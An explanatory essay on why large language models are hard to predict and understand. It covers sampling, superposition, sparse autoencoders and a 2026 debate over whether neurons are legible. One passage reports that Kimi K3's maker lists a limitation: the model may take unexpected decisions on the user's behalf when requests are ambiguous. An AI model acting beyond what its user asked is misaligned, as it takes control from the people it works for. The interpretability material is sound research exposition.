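# Why large AI models behave unpredictably: size, random sampling and sensitivity to order

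## What it means for a model's behaviour to be unpredictable

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces more text, such as the answer to a question. Chatbots and coding assistants run on such models. Engineers choose a mathematical form with a very large number of adjustable values, and a training process sets those values from examples, so the engineers do not write the rules by which the model picks its words. They can therefore know every step of the model's arithmetic and still find its behaviour surprising.

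The essay *Deterministic, But Not Reliable* describes "unpredictable" as a catch-all. People apply the word to a model that invents a citation, a model that gives two different answers to the same question, and a safety refusal that holds for one phrasing of a request but fails for another. These problems have different causes, and fixing one may not fix the others. Telling them apart requires some vocabulary, starting with how a model computes its output.

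### How a language model produces text

The adjustable numbers are the model's parameters, or weights. They start at arbitrary values, and training improves them. A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) trained a model at Google on about 3.3 billion words from books and the English Wikipedia. They picked 15% of the tokens at random, hid most of those, and had the model guess what belonged there. For each batch of guesses, a training procedure of this kind works out how the error would change if each parameter moved slightly, then moves all of them a little in the direction that reduces the error. Training stops after a great many of these steps, and the parameters no longer change in ordinary use.

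One run of the finished calculation, from input to output scores, is a forward pass. It ends with a raw score, or logit, for every token in the model's vocabulary. BERT had a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens; the specification sheet of Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, a Chinese model from July 2026, lists 160,000. A formula called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. If token i has logit z_i, its probability is

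p_i = e^(z_i) / (e^(z_1) + e^(z_2) + … + e^(z_n))

where n is the size of the vocabulary. Suppose the text so far is "The cat sat on the" and only three tokens are in play: "mat" with a logit of 2, "sofa" with 1 and "roof" with 0. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the probabilities come to 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%.

The program then picks one token. It can always take the highest-scoring token, which is called greedy decoding, or it can draw one at random in proportion to the probabilities, so that "roof" turns up about one time in eleven. It then appends the chosen token to the text and runs another forward pass on the longer text. An answer of 500 tokens takes about 500 forward passes. (BERT filled gaps rather than writing continuations, but OpenAI's GPT, from the same year, already worked from left to right.) Since every chosen token becomes part of the input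 for the next pass, a different choice near the start can change the rest of the answer.

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer passes its input through a stack of layers, and in each layer an operation called attention mixes information from other tokens into each token's representation. In a model that writes from left to right, each token can draw only on itself and the tokens before it.

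A recurrent network reads its input one item at a time and stores its memory of earlier items in a list of numbers called the hidden state. Each new item changes that list, so information about the first item lasts only if every later update preserves it.

### How large the models have become

Describing language models as having "hundreds of millions of parameters" was accurate around 2018. Devlin and colleagues released BERT that October in two sizes, with 110 million and 340 million parameters, and chose the smaller size to match GPT. In July 2025, the Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025) reported a model with 1 trillion. A year later, according to the news agency AAP, the largest Chinese models had 1.6 trillion until Kimi K3 arrived with 2.8 trillion, roughly 8,200 times as many as the larger BERT. MiniMax's M4 followed in December 2026 with 2.74 trillion, according to TechNode's *MiniMax launches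 M4 flagship model with million-token context and domestic chip support* (2026).

Kimi K3 and M4 use only some of the parameters in these totals for any one token. Most of K3's parameters are in 896 blocks, known as experts, and the model selects 16 of them for each token, so it uses about 104 billion parameters at a time. M4 uses 66 billion. Even so, K3 applies about 300 times as many parameters to a token as the larger BERT had in total. Some developers don't publish their figures, so the record is also skewed towards those that do. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the field, has to estimate training compute from benchmark scores when a model's details are not reported.

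### Four properties, and control

Four separate questions hide inside the word "unpredictable".

- **Legibility:** can a person work out what the model will do, and why, by inspecting its parts?
- **Repeatability:** does the same request to the same model give the same output again?
- **Stability:** does a small or meaningless change to the input leave the output essentially unchanged?
- **Predictability:** can someone forecast the output, or the probability of each kind of output, before running the model on that input?

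None of the four depends on whether the output is good, which is easiest to see with repeatability. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures something close to this and calls it "consistency". An AI agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself, attempts the same task several times. If p is the share of attempts that succeed, the task's score is (2p − 1)². The score is 1 if the agent succeeds every time or fails every time, 0.64 if it succeeds nine times in ten, and 0 if it succeeds half the time.

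Their nearest measure of stability is "robustness". They reword the instructions without changing the meaning, or reorder the fields of a data record, then divide the agent's accuracy after the change by its accuracy before, capping the result at 1. This is a looser test than the definition above, because it compares averages, which can hide a good deal of instability. If an agent solves 80 tasks out of 100 before the rewording and 80 after it, but fails on 20 different ones, its robustness score is 1 even though the result changed on 40 tasks.

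Usage differs most for the term "predictability". Rabanser and colleagues ask whether an agent's stated confidence matches its results, so that it completes about 80% of the tasks on which it reports 80% confidence. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) uses a broader definition. The forecast may come from anyone or anything, including a second, simpler model, and it usually concerns a measurable outcome such as success or safety, because forecasting every word of an answer is often impractical and sometimes pointless. The paper illustrates this with imaginary self-driving systems that all have the same average performance of 62.5%. One of them does badly mainly as the road gets more winding, so a single curve fitted to windingness forecasts its performance quite well. Two others show no such simple pattern. A passenger about to cross a mountain would much rather have the first system,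 but could not identify it from the average alone.

The same example shows how predictability differs from legibility, since people can learn that the car does badly on bends without examining its software. A failure can also be legible but unpredictable. An engineer may trace a delivery robot's failure in detail afterwards, even though there was no way to predict it. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* treats unpredictability as more serious than illegibility. That seems right when deciding whether to send the robot out at all, because an explanation after the failure only helps with the next robot.

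Control here means changing a model's behaviour in the intended way without unforeseen effects, which is more demanding than being able to switch the model off or overrule it. For example, a developer who retrains a model to refuse dangerous requests also wants it to keep answering harmless questions as before. Control depends on predictability because the developer needs to predict, to some extent, how the retrained model will behave on requests that nobody has tried yet.

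### Four small systems that pull the properties apart

Much simpler systems than language models show how little one property implies about another.

Whether a fair die is predictable depends on what one is trying to forecast. The die has no hidden workings and its odds are well understood, but the result varies from roll to roll. Any guess about the next roll has only a one in six chance of being right. The long-run share of sixes is much easier to forecast. In 600 rolls one should expect about 100 sixes, and in roughly 95% of such runs the count will fall between 82 and 118. A casino can plan its business around the long-run share without knowing the next roll.

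Another example is a **sorted lookup table** with a billion entries, like an enormous telephone directory. No person could read it through, but anyone can find the number for a given name in at most 30 comparisons by opening the directory in the middle, discarding the half that cannot contain the name, and repeating. So size alone does not make a system hard to predict. The directory is not stable, however, because changing one letter of the name can return a completely different number.

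A **seeded pseudo-random generator** is a short rule that turns a starting number, the seed, into a sequence that looks random. A toy version multiplies the current number by 5, adds 3, and keeps the remainder after division by 16. A seed of 7 always yields 6, 1, 8, 11, 10, 5, and anyone who knows the rule and sees one number can compute the next. Generators built for cryptography hide most of their internal state and start from seeds with as many as 2^256 possible values, and there is no publicly known practical way to forecast a well-designed one from its output. Predictability therefore also depends on what the forecaster knows, since an observer without the seed can only guess the next number even when the rule is public and the sequence is perfectly repeatable.

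The last system is the **logistic map**, which repeatedly replaces a number x between 0 and 1 with 4x(1 − x). Two copies started at 0.2 and 0.200001 reach 0.148 and 0.149 after 10 steps, 0.232 and 0.544 after 18, and 0.820 and 0.031 after 20. The gap roughly doubles per step on average, so a difference in the sixth decimal place becomes as large as the values themselves in only about 20 steps. The map involves no randomness, and the same starting value in the same arithmetic always gives the same sequence. Long-range forecasts fail because nobody measures a starting value with unlimited precision. Statistical forecasts still work. For example, from almost any starting point the sequence spends about 20% of its time below 0.1.

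| System | Legible? | Repeatable? | Stable? | Predictable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair die | Yes | No | The odds are, single rolls are not | The odds only |
| Sorted lookup table | Yes, one entry at a time | Yes | Not in general | Yes |
| Seeded generator | Yes | Yes, from the same seed | No | Only with the seed |
| Logistic map | Yes | Yes | No | A few steps ahead, then only statistically |

Control is also distinct from the rest. A person can edit one entry in the directory and be certain that only one answer will change. Loading a die shifts the odds in a known direction but doesn't let anyone determine the next roll. Steering the logistic map to within a tenth of a chosen value 20 steps ahead would require setting the starting value to about one part in ten million.

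### Where size, sampling and order come in

A large AI model can surprise its makers for at least three reasons, and each bears first on a different property.

A network's size can make it hard to understand because its parameters act jointly, and hardly any of them means anything alone. A directory can also have a large number of parts, but it stays easy to read because its entries are unrelated and a reader can ignore all but one.

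Random sampling of tokens threatens repeatability, but the draws normally come from a pseudo-random generator, so an operator who records the seed can in principle replay them. *Deterministic, But Not Reliable* points out that a transformer with fixed weights is in principle a deterministic function, so the same input produces the same scores. In practice, rounding differences in parallel arithmetic can change the scores, and Karelin, Nakajima and colleagues argue in *Indeterminism in Large Language Models* that the network can amplify these differences.

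Sensitivity to order can make a model's behaviour unstable when the order carries no meaning. For example, a user might list five job applicants and find that the model's preference changes with the order of their names. Models still need some sensitivity to order because it often does carry meaning, as in the difference between "dog bites man" and "man bites dog".

These concerns appear together in one product, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. The company tested it with random sampling switched on, at the setting that leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, and averaged most of the image and video scores over three runs, which would be unnecessary for a perfectly repeatable system. In the announcement of *Kimi K3*, the company warns that the quality of the model's output "may become highly unstable" if the surrounding software fails to pass its earlier reasoning back to it. The company also lists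 as a limitation that K3 may take unexpected decisions on the user's behalf when a request is ambiguous. It recommends controlling these decisions by writing stricter limits into the model's instructions, but the user has to test what else the new instructions change.

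## Why hundreds of millions of parameters resist human understanding

Reading out the 340 million parameters of the larger BERT model at one a second, day and night, would take about 10.8 years, and Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion would take nearly 89,000. Someone who had read every number in BERT still couldn't say why it fills a gap with "mat" rather than "sofa". Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* describes the same problem in newer models. Researchers can in theory read every parameter and record how strongly each internal component responds to a prompt. A neuroscientist would envy such data, but the numbers "don't add up to an explanation".

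The number of parameters can't be the whole reason they are hard to understand. A multiplication table with 18,440 rows and 18,440 columns also has about 340 million entries, but one short rule describes them all: each entry is its row number times its column number. Anyone who knows this rule can fill in a missing entry or spot a misprint. If someone shuffles the entries at random, the table stays the same size, but no short rule describes it. The difficulty of understanding a trained network therefore also depends on whether its weights have a short description.

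### The compressibility argument

Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, suggested that they may not. Their case comes down to three claims:

1. A person can have all the weights and the training code and still not understand the trained network.
2. Understanding it requires a short description that still predicts what the network does.
3. A network with broad, human-like abilities may have no such description.

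Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and students can learn what each line does. After training, the network's knowledge is in millions of weights. Researchers can inspect all of them, but Lillicrap and Kording write that nobody they know can explain how such a network tells a cat from a dog, except by pointing at the weights and the arithmetic.

A researcher with full access to a network can run it on any input, change any weight and run it again, which nobody can do with a brain. But each run only reveals what the network does on that input, so the researcher must run it again for the next one. Lillicrap and Kording consider knowing the training code a kind of understanding, and the more useful kind, because someone who knows the learning rule and the objective can build new networks for new tasks. The code explains how such networks come about,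 but nobody can predict from it alone what a particular network will do, since the same code produces a different network from different data.

**Understanding as a short description.** Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, yet a player who follows three rules never loses. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *Why We Care About Understanding*, express this kind of saving in terms of description length. If D is the data and M is a model of it, then M compresses the data when

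L(M) + L(D|M) < L(D)

where L is a length in bits and L(D|M) is what remains to be recorded once M is known. Suppose a coin lands heads 90% of the time. Writing down 1,000 flips one by one takes 1,000 bits. Someone who knows about the bias can give long runs of heads short codes and needs about 469 bits on average, plus perhaps 10 to state the bias itself.

However, compression doesn't always bring understanding. Johannes Kepler reduced two decades of Tycho Brahe's planetary observations to three laws. Queloz and Beckmann contrast him with a stenographer who shortens Brahe's tables by copying them in shorthand. No one could use the shorthand to predict where Venus will be next month, so it fails the requirement that the description must still predict. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) likewise treats compression as necessary but not sufficient for systematic understanding.

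It is less obvious that the description has to be short. Queloz and Beckmann suggest that people want short principles partly because they need to demonstrate what they know and teach it to others. A system without those needs could predict very well with a vast internal model that people couldn't read, which they call "opaque understanding". This weakens the claim that understanding in general requires a short description. It matters less for human understanding, because people have limited memory and time.

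Broad competence may not reduce to a few rules or parameters. Go has no known equivalent of the three rules for tic-tac-toe. Players have long tried to distil the game into books, but any small set of rules leaves out a lot about how to play better. Engineers could shrink image-recognition networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, but not readily below about 100,000 parameters. A person could read that many in 28 hours, but Lillicrap and Kording stress that the shrunken networks still make no sense to a human reader.

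They think the reason is that the world itself is complicated. Adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that clowns often hold them and that a famous song is about red ones. These facts don't follow from any general principle, and people recognise roughly 30,000 categories of objects, each with its own oddities.

The ImageNet figure reflects only what engineers had managed by 2019, and Lillicrap and Kording acknowledge that a full understanding of such a network may one day be possible. They also consider an analogy with physics, where nobody can track every atom in a gas but temperature and pressure still predict a great deal. They reply that gas atoms are interchangeable and keep traces of their past only briefly, while each brain cell may be unique and may carry traces of the animal's whole life. This is a good reason to doubt that a short description could reproduce everything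 the network does, but short descriptions might still predict some of its behaviour.

A stronger objection to the argument from compressibility is that a telephone directory doesn't compress well either, since no rule generates people's numbers. People can still understand the directory because its entries are unrelated. The argument is therefore incomplete without an explanation of why a reader can't understand a network one piece at a time.

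### How two neurons can hold five concepts

A neuron in an artificial network multiplies each number it receives by a parameter, adds up the results and passes the total through a simple function. One common function, ReLU, replaces negative totals with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The outputs of two neurons can be drawn as a point on a sheet of paper, with one axis for each neuron. A layer of 1,024 neurons needs 1,024 axes, or dimensions.

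In a distributed representation, each concept corresponds to a pattern across many neurons, which is harder to interpret than if every concept had its own neuron. Researchers often assume that each pattern is a direction in the space of possible neuron activations, and that the network adds these directions together when several concepts are present. In word representations, for example, taking the numbers for "king", subtracting those for "man" and adding those for "woman" gives roughly the numbers for "queen".

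Two neurons have room for only two perpendicular directions. Perpendicular directions are convenient because measuring along one picks up nothing from the other. But if a network has to record five concepts, "French", "dogs", "football", "law" and "cooking", with two neurons, it can space their directions 72 degrees apart around a circle, so that their tips form a regular pentagon.

A text that is in French, and involves none of the other four, sets the two neurons to (1, 0). To read the strength of a concept, a later layer multiplies each neuron's output by the matching coordinate of the concept's direction and adds the products. In the order above, the five readings are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. Only the first should be there, and the others are interference. The later layer can subtract 0.31 from every reading, let ReLU remove whatever is now zero or negative, and multiply the rest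 by 1.45 to bring "French" back to 1. The cleaned readings for three different texts are:

| Concepts in the text | French | Dogs | Football | Law | Cooking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| French and dogs | 1.45 | 1.45 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| French and football | 0 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A French text about dogs produces the right concepts at the wrong strength. The error is much worse for a French text about football, where "French" and "football" both disappear and "dogs", which lies between them on the circle, appears instead.

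How much this matters depends on how often concepts occur together. If each of the five appears independently in 5% of texts, two or more coincide in 2.3% of texts, and the readings are exact for all the others. If each appears in half of all texts, two or more coincide in 81%, and the scheme is nearly useless.

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work out the trade-off in sharing a single neuron between two concepts. One concept sets the neuron to 1 and the other sets it to −1, so when both are present they cancel out and the network misses both. If each concept is present independently with probability p, sharing the neuron produces 2p² errors per input on average, while giving it to one concept and ignoring the other produces p. Sharing therefore produces fewer errors whenever p is below one half. At 5%, it produces 0.5 errors per 100 inputs instead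 of 5.

### The toy-model experiment

This sharing is called superposition. A network represents more concepts than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) traces the idea to studies of word representations in 2016 and 2018, and credits Olah and colleagues with developing it into a hypothesis in 2020. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage, Hume and colleagues trained networks small enough to show it happening.

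The researchers generated the data themselves, so they knew exactly which concepts it contained. Each input was a list of concept strengths. To make concepts rare, they set most strengths to zero, and the rest were random values between 0 and 1. The network compressed the list into fewer numbers and rebuilt it, and training penalized mistakes on the more important concepts more heavily. With five concepts and two dimensions, the number of concepts the network stored depended on how rare they were. When concepts were always present, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each was absent 80% of the time, it stored four concepts in two opposite pairs and dropped the fifth. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged in a pentagon. A version without the ReLU step never stored more concepts than it had dimensions, however rare they were.

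The researchers also measured the share of a dimension that each concept received. When all the directions have length 1, a concept's share is 1 divided by the sum of its direction's squared overlaps with all the directions, including itself. For the pentagon the sum is 1 + 2(0.31²) + 2(0.81²), or about 2.5, so each concept gets two fifths of a dimension. In larger networks, with 400 equally important concepts and 30 dimensions, the shares clustered at fractions that matched those of pairs, triangles, tetrahedra and pentagons.

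This showed that training can produce superposition in at least some networks. Elhage and colleagues were very unsure how much would carry over to real networks, and suspected that the neat shapes came partly from the toy setup. Researchers still disagreed in 2026 about whether superposition explains the neurons of large language models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) called it a hypothesis, while *Representational Capacity* (2026) said there was direct evidence for it.

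### Why wide layers have so much room

A space of n dimensions has room for only n exactly perpendicular directions, but when n is large it can hold far more nearly perpendicular ones, which a two-dimensional picture can't show. In *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors*, Luisto (2025) measures the overlap between two directions by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 0 for a right angle. Allowing overlaps between -0.1 and 0.1 means accepting angles from 84 to 96 degrees. According to *Blessing of dimensionality* (2018), Kainen and Kůrková discovered in 1993 that the number of such directions can grow exponentially with n.

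If directions in d dimensions are chosen at random, the largest overlap between one of them and any of N others is roughly √(2 ln N / d). Because this depends on the logarithm of N, adding directions increases the overlap very little. *how much superposition is there* compares 100,000 directions in 768 dimensions, the width of the small GPT-2, with 10 trillion in 8,192. The formula gives about 0.17 for the first and 0.09 for the second, even though the second has 100 million times as many directions.

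Solving the formula for the number of nearly perpendicular directions shows how sharply that number depends on width. At an overlap of 0.1, the formula gives about 6 × 10^17 directions in 8,192 dimensions, but only about 170 in the 1,024 dimensions of the larger BERT. The second estimate is too low, because 1,024 directions can be exactly perpendicular in that space. Luisto warns that the standard theorems give poor estimates below several thousand dimensions. If BERT could tolerate an overlap of 0.2, the estimate would rise to about 780 million.

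Small overlaps can still add up. If 20 other concepts are active and each overlaps a given direction by 0.1, the interference can reach 2, twice the strength of a real signal. To keep the total below a fixed limit when k concepts are active, each overlap has to shrink in proportion to 1/k, so by the formula above the width must grow with k². *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) proves that no arrangement does much better if later layers read concepts by simple weighted sums. A layer therefore needs about four times the width to handle twice as many concepts at once, but only about twice the width to square the number it can store, say from a thousand to a million.

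### A neuron with several meanings

Researchers call a neuron polysemantic when it responds to several unrelated things. Superposition produces such neurons, but they can also occur without it. If two neurons represent only two concepts, with directions at 45 and 135 degrees, the first concept sets the neurons to (0.71, 0.71) and the second sets them to (−0.71, 0.71), so each neuron's output changes with both concepts. The directions are perpendicular, so a reader who knows them can recover both concepts without interference. Shi and colleagues also describe small networks that had enough neurons for every concept, but in which neurons still acquired several meanings because of the random values from which training started.

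In the rotated example, someone trying to interpret the network can turn the axes by 45 degrees to give each concept its own axis. No rotation can do this under superposition, because there are more concepts than axes.

This fills a gap in the compressibility argument. A parameter that feeds a shared neuron affects every concept whose direction involves that neuron, so its value, unlike a directory entry, means little without the rest. Besides superposition, redundancy makes a network hard to understand part by part. Quanta Magazine reports that researchers have found separate clusters of components that do exactly the same job, and components that take over when researchers switch off another. A researcher who removes a component and sees no change therefore can't conclude that it was doing nothing.

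### Would another kind of system be easier to read?

A network stores its weights in matrices, which are rectangular blocks of numbers. Contributors to the forum LessWrong often complain about these "giant inscrutable matrices", and many conclude that developers should build AI out of something more readable. The 2023 LessWrong essay *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* argues that matrices may be the most readable option available.

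The essay observes that every generally intelligent system so far, animal or artificial, consists of a huge number of simple connected units, and that such a system is easiest to inspect when it is stored as matrices on a digital computer. The calculation runs in a fixed order, and anyone can copy the file. Brain cells fire at irregular times, and if engineers built artificial neurons as physical devices, just reading the strength of a connection could be a major undertaking. Lillicrap and Kording likewise think an image-recognition network is far easier to understand than a brain, since researchers have all the information and can run any experiment.

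Even if artificial networks are easier to read than brains, they can still be hard to understand, and one commenter with years of experience in brain research disputed that they are easier. The substantia nigra, a small region deep in the brain, does much the same job in the same place in every person and even in other species, whereas training can put a function anywhere in an artificial network or spread it over several layers.

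The essay also claims that the difficulty comes from the subject matter, because any system that predicted human writing as well as GPT-4 would have to encode an equally detailed picture of the world and would be just as hard to understand. It gives the example of an imaginary astronomer in 1600 who dismisses Brahe's tables as inscrutable shortly before Kepler finds laws in them. A commenter pointed out that Brahe's tables were measurements of something that obeys simple laws, while a network's weights are the mechanism itself, and the essay gives no reason to expect simple laws behind them.

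The pentagon shows that subject matter can't be the whole explanation. With five neurons, the network could give "French" and the other four concepts a neuron each, and anyone could identify them. With two neurons, the concepts and texts are the same, but the reader has to find five overlapping directions and can mistake French football for dogs. A shortage of neurons makes each concept harder to isolate, while subject matter determines how much there is to read. Another commenter raised superposition as a similar objection, and the essay's author conceded that the essay said too little about the concrete difficulties.

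Some critics went further and argued that a full explanation of a network would amount to a readable program that does the same job, so researchers could aim to write that program directly. The author replied that a program can exist without anyone being able to find it. Any ReLU network has an equivalent decision tree, a long series of yes-or-no questions, but for many tasks a search that starts from decision trees would probably never find it. This is a good reply to the idea of writing the program by hand, but a weaker one to a more modest proposal from the same discussion, to keep training matrices but separate a system's knowledge of the world from the part that chooses its actions. The knowledge might stay hard to read while the part that chooses actions became much simpler. The author supported such designs but doubted how far developers could take them, and one commenter recalled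 that earlier attempts had not worked very well.

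## How much of a large model researchers can now read

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained network turns its input into its output. Researchers in this field have labeled hundreds of thousands of neurons, and in October 2026 one of them argued that most neurons in large language models are legible after all. How much that would help depends on what researchers want to do. One aim is to name the network's parts by working out what each neuron or pattern of neurons responds to. A harder aim is to explain a particular answer by tracing how the parts together produced it. A third is to predict what the model will do with new inputs. Researchers could name every part and still be unable to explain an answer or predict the next one.

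### Labelling a neuron

Labelling neurons by hand is slow, so in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to label the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model. First, GPT-4 reads pieces of text alongside the neuron's activity on them and writes a short explanation. The Decoder cites a neuron that fires on references to "movies, characters, and entertainment". GPT-4 then uses only the explanation to guess how strongly the neuron would fire on each token of a text. The explanation's score depends on how closely these guesses match the real activity.

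Most of the explanations were poor. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* reports that only 5,203 of them, or 1.7%, captured more than half of the variation in their neuron's activity. This was partly due to GPT-4's limitations. OpenAI's announcement of the study reported that GPT-4 wrote worse explanations than people did, and that scores rose when it had to look for counterexamples and revise its first attempt. The 1.7% is therefore the share of neurons that GPT-4 could explain briefly in 2023, and the share that anyone could ever explain may be much higher.

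*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* applied two tests to the better labels. The first checks whether a neuron fires on all the text that refers to the concept in its label and on no other text. The second checks whether the network uses the neuron to handle that concept, by changing the neuron's value and looking for an effect on the output. Even the labels in which GPT-4 had most confidence had high error rates, and the neurons had little or no causal effect of the kind their labels implied. For example, a neuron might fire on most mentions of films, while the network's answers about films depend mainly on other neurons.

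### Splitting activity into features

If the superposition hypothesis is right and concepts occupy overlapping directions, single neurons are the wrong things to label. From 2023, many researchers turned to sparse autoencoders instead. A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained on the activity of the first. It takes the outputs x of a layer and converts them into a much longer list of feature strengths, f_1 to f_m, most of which are zero. Each feature has its own direction, and the autoencoder multiplies each direction by the feature's strength and adds up the results to get x̂, its reconstruction of x. A common form of training minimizes

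‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f_1 + f_2 + … + f_m)

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second penalizes active features, and λ sets the strength of that penalty. Researchers can then label each feature as they would a neuron.

In the earlier example of two neurons that hold five concepts, the penalty can lead to the right answer or the wrong one. A French text sets the neurons to (1, 0). An autoencoder that has found the right five directions can reproduce this with "French" at strength 1, or with "dogs" and "cooking" at a combined strength of 3.24. The penalty is lower for "French", which is correct. But a French text about football sets the neurons to (0.19, 0.59), which the autoencoder can reproduce with "French" and "football" at a combined strength of 2, or with "dogs" alone at 0.62. The penalty therefore leads it to use "dogs", which is wrong even though the reconstruction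 is perfect. An exact coincidence like this is much less likely in a layer with thousands of neurons, but a low reconstruction error still doesn't guarantee that the features are correct.

Early results were encouraging. *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, an overview for general readers, describes a feature for "God" that researchers found in a deliberately simple model with 512 neurons. But by 2024 and 2025, features that had seemed precise had turned out to be vague. A feature labelled "God" might activate on any awe-inspiring text, or on text with no apparent connection to religion. Different teams had also found different features in the same model.

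The features also weren't especially useful, since autoencoders generally failed to beat simpler methods at practical jobs such as detecting lies. *Methodological disaster zone* mentions that they did worse than simple baselines on AxBench, a benchmark for detecting concepts and steering models with them. One of the simplest alternatives is a linear probe, which can average a network's activity over many examples of a concept and treat the result as that concept's direction. Unlike probes, autoencoders don't require anyone to choose the concepts in advance. But Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, note that no proper quantitative comparison had supported the claim that autoencoders produce features with single meanings.

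### The random-network test

Researchers have also trained sparse autoencoders on transformers with random weights, which have learned nothing. In many cases, these autoencoders scored about as well as those for trained transformers, both on reconstructing activations and on how well automatic labels matched the features.

A、transformer with random weights still receives real text, so its activity can contain patterns that match real words. Suppose the random weights turn the token "dog" into an arbitrary but fairly consistent pattern of activity. An autoencoder can find that pattern, and a labelling program can correctly label it "the word dog", even though the network has learned nothing about dogs. One hypothesis is that the input already contains many overlapping concepts and a random network largely preserves them.

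The finding makes a high average score weak evidence that an autoencoder has found what a model learned. A network that can't do anything useful can get a similar score, so the score can't be measuring what makes the trained network useful. Some features of trained networks are still clearly products of learned computation rather than artefacts. The finding also doesn't weaken causal tests. If strengthening a "French" feature makes a model answer in French, a random network's similar score can't explain that result, because the random network couldn't answer in any language.

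### The cat-and-car neuron

On 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata challenged the assumption that had made autoencoders seem necessary, which is that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neuron. His essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that researchers had misread the main evidence for this. Cammarata worked on the 2023 labelling study at OpenAI before moving to Goodfire, an interpretability startup. He also helped to write the 2020 paper behind much of the older view, as IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* notes.

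One neuron in InceptionV1, a Google image-recognition model from 2014, fires on both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Researchers have looked for a trait that the two share. *What are polysemantic neurons* explains that if the neuron detected sleekness, for example, snakes and ferrets should activate it too. In experiments of this kind, the neuron responded only to cats and cars.

Cammarata looked at the same images and saw a V shape in the pointed face of a cat and in the front of a car seen at an angle. The neuron also fires on fox faces, V-shaped flames and the corners of pool tables, and round shapes suppress it. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that the neuron doesn't respond to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. The older experiments could rule out sleekness but not a trait nobody had thought of. According to HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability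 Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron does still detect cats and cars, which share the V shape.

The essay makes a similar case for language models. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", grew to detect "diy", and ended up firing on "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Another fired mostly on "pr", but also on some Bengali and on encoded web addresses. This mixture looked arbitrary until Cammarata decoded the addresses and found "pr" words in them. He calls this growth from one meaning to related ones "recursive generalization". Cammarata helped propose both this explanation and superposition, and now thinks recursive generalization explains most neurons that seem to have several meanings.

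An explanation of what a neuron detects is less convincing when the interpreter had a lot of freedom in choosing it. *The Beauty of Something Grown*, a sympathetic account of the essay, describes a hypothetical neuron that fires on red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles and insulin, and suggests that the common thread might be that Italy produces them all. That could be right, but a resourceful person or AI model can find a theme in almost any list of five things. The V shape is more convincing because it also lets us predict which other images should activate the neuron and which should not. Those images are strong evidence if Cammarata checked them after settling on the V shape, but weaker evidence if they helped him think of it.

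### Why 1.7%, 70% and 90% are not comparable

Three figures dominated the coverage of the essay, and the jump from the first to the others looks like an enormous advance.

| Model | Units examined | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, 2023 | All 307,200 neurons | A short explanation by GPT-4 captures over half the variation in activity | 1.7% |
| GPT-2 XL, 2026 | A random sample of 500 neurons | The neuron has one main meaning | About 70% |
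| Qwen3-32B, 2026 | Neuron poles | The pole has one main job, often with small related offshoots | About 90% |

The definitions of success are a bigger problem than the sample of 500, since chance alone would rarely move a result of 70% by more than about four percentage points. A neuron can have one main meaning and still fail the 2023 test. Suppose a text has 1,000 tokens, 100 of them in legal passages, and a neuron fires at strength 8 on 25 of those 100 and nowhere else. "Legal text" seems a fair label, but it doesn't identify which 25 tokens the neuron fires on, so the best guess from the label alone is a strength of 2 on every legal token. That guess accounts for only 23% of the variation. The neuron would fail the 2023 test and could pass the 2026 one, even though nobody had learned anything more about it.

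The people and tools also changed. In 2023, GPT-4 wrote one short explanation for each neuron, whereas Cammarata worked with much newer AI tools. Some of the increase therefore probably comes from real improvements in labelling, but nobody can say how much without applying the 2023 test to the new labels.

The figure for Qwen3-32B, a much larger model from Alibaba, also differs in what it counts. A neuron in this model can output a positive or a negative number, and the audit counts these two ends, or poles, separately. A neuron that does one job when positive and an unrelated job when negative therefore counts as two successes. If 10% of poles lack a single main job, between 10% and 20% of neurons have at least one such pole. The audit classified about another 7% of poles as having two related jobs and left 2% to 4% unexplained. In a model with a million neurons, that would be 40,000 to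 80,000 unexplained poles. According to HeadTopics, the figures depend on the thresholds chosen.

It would help to know how a copy of Qwen3-32B with random weights performs on the same audit, and to see the technical paper Cammarata promised, which had not yet appeared when IBTimes UK reported on the essay. The essay mentions similar results for models as large as Kimi K3 but leaves the details to that paper. It describes its thesis as a working hypothesis.

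### The objections

An OpenAI employee predicted that people might remember the essay as a major moment in scientific history, while Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of AI, responded with a sceptical parable. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, found the work interesting but, as IBTimes UK reports, "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". Nanda thinks the essay's definition of a neuron with a single meaning is too loose, and several of its examples still look to him like neurons with more than one meaning.

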